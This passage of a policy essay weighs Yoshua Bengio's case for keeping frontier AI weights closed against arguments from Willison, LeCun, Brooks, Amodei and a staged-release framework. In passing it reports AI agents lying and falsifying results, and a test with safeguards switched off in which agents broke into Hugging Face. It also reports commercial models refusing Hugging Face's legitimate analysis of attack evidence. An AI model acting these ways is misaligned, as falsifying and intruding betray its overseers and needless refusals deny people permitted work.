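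They provide no direct evidence that open weights make such failures more common. Still, if Bengio is right that the behaviour comes from training, publishing a model's weights would not remove it. *Les agents IA chinois adoptent déjà les mauvaises habitudes des agents américains* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that agents built on Chinese models also lie and falsify results. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so some open-weight agents probably behave this way. Falsifying a result is, however, far less serious than breaking into another company.

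OpenAI had also switched off the model's safeguards for the test that led to the July attack, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Anyone with a private copy of an open model could switch off its safeguards too, with less supervision than at OpenAI. If open models remain six or seven months behind in hacking, people outside the companies could be running similarly capable systems by early 2027.

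Willison himself sees the attack as an argument for wider access to models, and thinks it made the strongest case yet that unequal access is making software harder to secure. But his account also includes a detail that supports Bengio. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. If the agents had been running on a private copy of an open model, Hugging Face would have had to rely on whoever was running that copy to come forward, and that person might not have known what the agents had done.

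## Concentrated power and who should decide on a release

If developers keep the weights of their best models private, everyone else depends on a few companies and the governments with authority over them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. It is also the strongest objection to Bengio, because someone can agree with him about misuse and loss of control and still think it worse to let so few companies and governments control the technology.

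Nobody can cut off a customer who has already downloaded a model's weights, but customers who depend on the developer for access can lose it. In June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, as BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) reports. When Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of American firms that spring, the Bank of England had to press the company for access on behalf of British banks, according to Nolan.

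Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power. In his July 2023 testimony, he asked how governments could regulate access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". That December, he warned senators that if a single closed system were far more capable than any other, and an authoritarian government seized it or its owner lost control of it, nobody else would have a comparable system to defend themselves with.

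### Training costs and the spread of power

In the 2024 essay, Bengio accepts that open release gives more people access to AI but doubts that it solves the problem of concentrated power. The cost of training the most advanced systems is growing exponentially, so he expects that very few organisations will be able to afford it and that they will hold immense power. Publishing one model's weights does not change who can build the next one, and the developer can stop publishing at any time. Meta did much to popularise open-weight models, but Brooks (2025) writes in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed.

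One reply is that people can run, inspect and adapt a frontier model without being able to train one. On 27 July 2026, Willison noted that seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Brooks counted more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* recounts how Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the July break-in at their company with commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked every query because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

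None of these people needed to train a frontier model, so Bengio's answer is incomplete. It treats power over AI as the power to build it, but a company also has power if it can watch its customers, refuse them or cut them off. It gives up most of that power when it publishes the weights, but not all of it. Moonshot's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with it, and Willison found that most of the seven providers charged the same price as Moonshot. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so publishing them mainly helps companies, universities and governments rather than individuals.

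Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more than the ability to build it. This helps a middle-sized country a lot if it fears being cut off from AI, but much less if it fears that some company or government will build a system far stronger than anyone else's and keep it to itself.

### Bengio's alternative

Bengio wants to keep the most capable models closed and put the organisations that hold them under public control. Above all, he wants a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether a developer may publish such a model. This would take the decision away from people who profit from a release while others bear much of the risk. The regulator would treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as drug regulators do with a new medicine. In April 2026, Bengio told Nolan that AI needed an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration.

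Setting the standard of proof would be difficult. Bengio says that nobody yet knows how to make a human-level AI reliably behave as intended, so a regulator that insisted on strong proof might have to refuse every such model, open or closed. If it accepted weaker evidence, its decisions would depend heavily on who designed the tests.

A regulator could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand these systems and can offer a regulator's staff much better pay. In the 2024 essay, Bengio complains that the tech lobby has deflected or weakened legislation in many countries. Capture could also happen without lobbying. Brooks points out that existing standards of reasonable care come mainly from the practices of closed developers. If a regulator expected every developer to monitor its users and suspend accounts,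 no open model could meet the standard, and the closed companies would be rid of their cheapest competitors.

Bengio suggests that a regulator that lacks expertise could rely on private non-profits that compete to design better tests. This would work only if the regulator chose the tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

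Licensing would limit who could hold an advanced model. To stop a few licensed corporations from dominating, Bengio wanted a substantial fraction of licence holders to be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-good objectives. If universities and public bodies also held the weights, no single company could cut off everyone's access. But each additional holder would give thieves another place to steal the weights, which they could then post publicly. Licensing would also give great power to whoever issued the licences. A government could refuse them to its critics or to foreigners, and the American decision of June 2026 makes the worry about foreigners realistic.

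Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to include representatives of civil society, independent scientists and the international community on their boards. These directors could object to a dangerous plan before the public heard of it. However, they would depend on managers for information, and formal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later, after most employees had threatened to leave.

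Bengio would also give trusted researchers controlled access to the code, with technical measures to stop them from taking it away. This would preserve much of the academic safety research that he counted as a benefit of earlier open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of this research requires the model's parameters, so the access would have to include them. Whoever decided which researchers to trust could exclude the harshest critics. The arrangement also would not help a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines, or a company in Hugging Face's position.

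The most ambitious proposal is a network of government-funded, non-profit frontier laboratories in several liberal democracies. The laboratories would share information so that if one lost control of its system, or someone misused it, the others could help defend against that system. In July 2023, Bengio preferred a network to a single centre because independent teams would pursue different ideas and the network would be more robust.

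This plan relies on good AIs to stop a bad one, but Bengio opposes open release partly because they may be unable to stop one that uses a biological weapon. A pathogen would spread just as fast if the good AIs belonged to public laboratories. The laboratories would be easier to supervise than a million private owners, but if they shared their methods, they might also share a flaw.

A network of frontier laboratories would also be expensive. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is a small version of the idea, and it is preparing to expand to Berlin, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Its Canadian and German funding equals about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors last valued Anthropic. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) mentions a plan to secure billions more, which such a network would certainly need.

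### The case for releasing by default

Many companies that build or use AI want governments to leave open weights alone. Their best-known statement is an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) explains in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft coordinated the letter. Its public face, however, was Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who shared it in his first post on X.

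On the first day, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. OpenAI and Google signed within three days. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations, but Anthropic was not among them. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed, so their signatures show that they oppose restrictions, but not that they intend to publish frontier weights.

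The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that each becomes a single point of failure if the world relies on only a few. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders, but GLM 5.2 was good enough for that work, and a rule covering only the most capable models might not have affected that model.

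The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a point on which they disagree with Bengio. A government can recall most products once there is evidence of harm, but by the time someone has shown that a published model is dangerous, it is too late to recall it.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to support the letter. Anyone who runs an open model needs chips, and Shepard (2026) notes that open weights could increase AI adoption worldwide and so raise sales at companies like Nvidia. Anthropic, the main holdout, has the opposite interest. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, denied ever advocating a ban and agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

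LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is more concerned with culture and democracy. In a speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he argued that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, so he thinks it very dangerous for a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, to own them all. He wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that societies need a diverse press.

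LeCun also has a possible answer to Bengio's point about training costs. Project Tapestry, which he and colleagues started through the non-profit AI Alliance, invites countries, universities and companies to train one large model together. Each partner trains on its own data with its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters, so no partner has to pay for the whole model or hand over its data. If this worked at the frontier, smaller countries could together build a model that none of them could afford alone. But Tapestry held its first workshop only in May 2026, and Bengio's concerns about publishing weights would apply to its model as much as to any other.

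LeCun is less convincing on the dangers. He called the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI with restricting the printing press in the 15th century. But an AI agent can carry out an attack, while a press only reproduces what people have written. In the same speech, LeCun said that language models are smart in just two areas, coding and mathematics, but coding is the skill that matters most for hacking.

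LeCun's case for diversity does not depend on that comparison. Models below Bengio's threshold could provide much of what he wants, since an assistant can speak Kazakh without being able to hack a computer network. But LeCun expects people to use whichever system is best. If he is right, weaker open models will not protect anyone's culture for long, and Bengio's proposals offer little to replace them.

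Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the image-generator company Stability AI, comes closer to Bengio in practice. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Such measures include fixing vulnerable software and controlling the ingredients of weapons. Without open models at the frontier, he foresees a "digital feudalism" in which workers and small businesses rent essential tools from a few companies. Yet he accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release and make developers share the findings and document their decision.

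Brooks and Bengio could both support testing. They differ mainly over what should happen when the results are unclear, with Brooks letting the developer publish and Bengio making it wait. In August 2025, Brooks judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's hacking results have since weakened that judgement, although there is still little evidence of actual harm. If the delay Bengio prefers proves unnecessary, the developer can publish later, but by then a few companies or a government may have used the delay to entrench themselves, which could also be hard to undo.

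### Chinese developers and international agreement

No national regulator can decide alone whether a model's weights are released. Moonshot published K3's weights from China, and neither an American nor a Canadian agency could have stopped it. The company had good reasons to publish. US export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that open weights let a developer benefit from computing power other companies have already built. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI.

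A national rule would still have some effect. American companies have the strongest models, and as long as they do not publish the weights, open models will probably stay some months behind. The size of that gap would depend largely on Chinese developers.

In July 2026, parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, including a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to reports that PPC Land describes. Amodei replied for Anthropic that such a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be behind them. He also wrote that the administration had moved towards testing models before release. The reported proposals are far from a settled American policy on open weights, and a ban on business use would leave the model files available to everyone else.

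Bengio has asked for international rules since 2023, when he proposed a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the April interview with Nolan, he said any meaningful response had to include an agreement with China. He thinks both countries have an interest in one, since an AI that escaped control would not be confined to one country. Verification is the harder condition, because software is easy to alter and hide. A ban on publishing frontier weights would be easier to verify than a limit on secret training, because a public release is visible to everyone, though detecting a release would not reverse it.

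Bengio suggested that members of an agreement might enforce it by excluding from the AI supply chain any country that refused to sign. Chan says limited computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese companies, so withholding more chips could encourage the releases the agreement was meant to prevent, even if it also slowed the training of stronger models.

Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China is possible because China too would suffer from AI-assisted biological weapons. Bengio has become pessimistic about the timing, writing in his October letter that he did not believe governments were on track to regulate sufficiently in time. He recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to place atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year.

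### Release in stages

A developer can also choose something between full release and none. In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, published a framework for making that choice, in which Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They say a developer may publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions, should release a yellow one in stages or with restrictions, and should suspend the release of a red one. For a yellow model, the developer could, for example, give access first to vetted researchers, allow only approved users to download it, or host it while an evaluation continues.

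To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, how much it could do after malicious fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be too dangerous now but acceptable once hospitals and power companies have better defences. Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can do so little after releasing an open model.

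They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Security partners tested the model first, which gave some defenders at most a few weeks' warning, much less than they had with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later tests showed that the delay had not made the published model hard to misuse.

Bengio's main objection would be that Z.ai made the decision itself. Z.ai also helped write the framework that presents the release as an example. The framework does not examine loss of control, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than closed release does. Bengio's case on that point rests mostly on reasoning, but a release of weights is irreversible, so a developer has grounds to consider a plausible danger before there is evidence for it.

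A government could adopt the three zones and let a regulator decide where each model belongs. A public body would then make the decision, as Bengio wants, and developers could still publish most models freely. Since a Chinese company helped design the scheme, it may also be a more realistic starting point for talks with China than a general ban on open weights.
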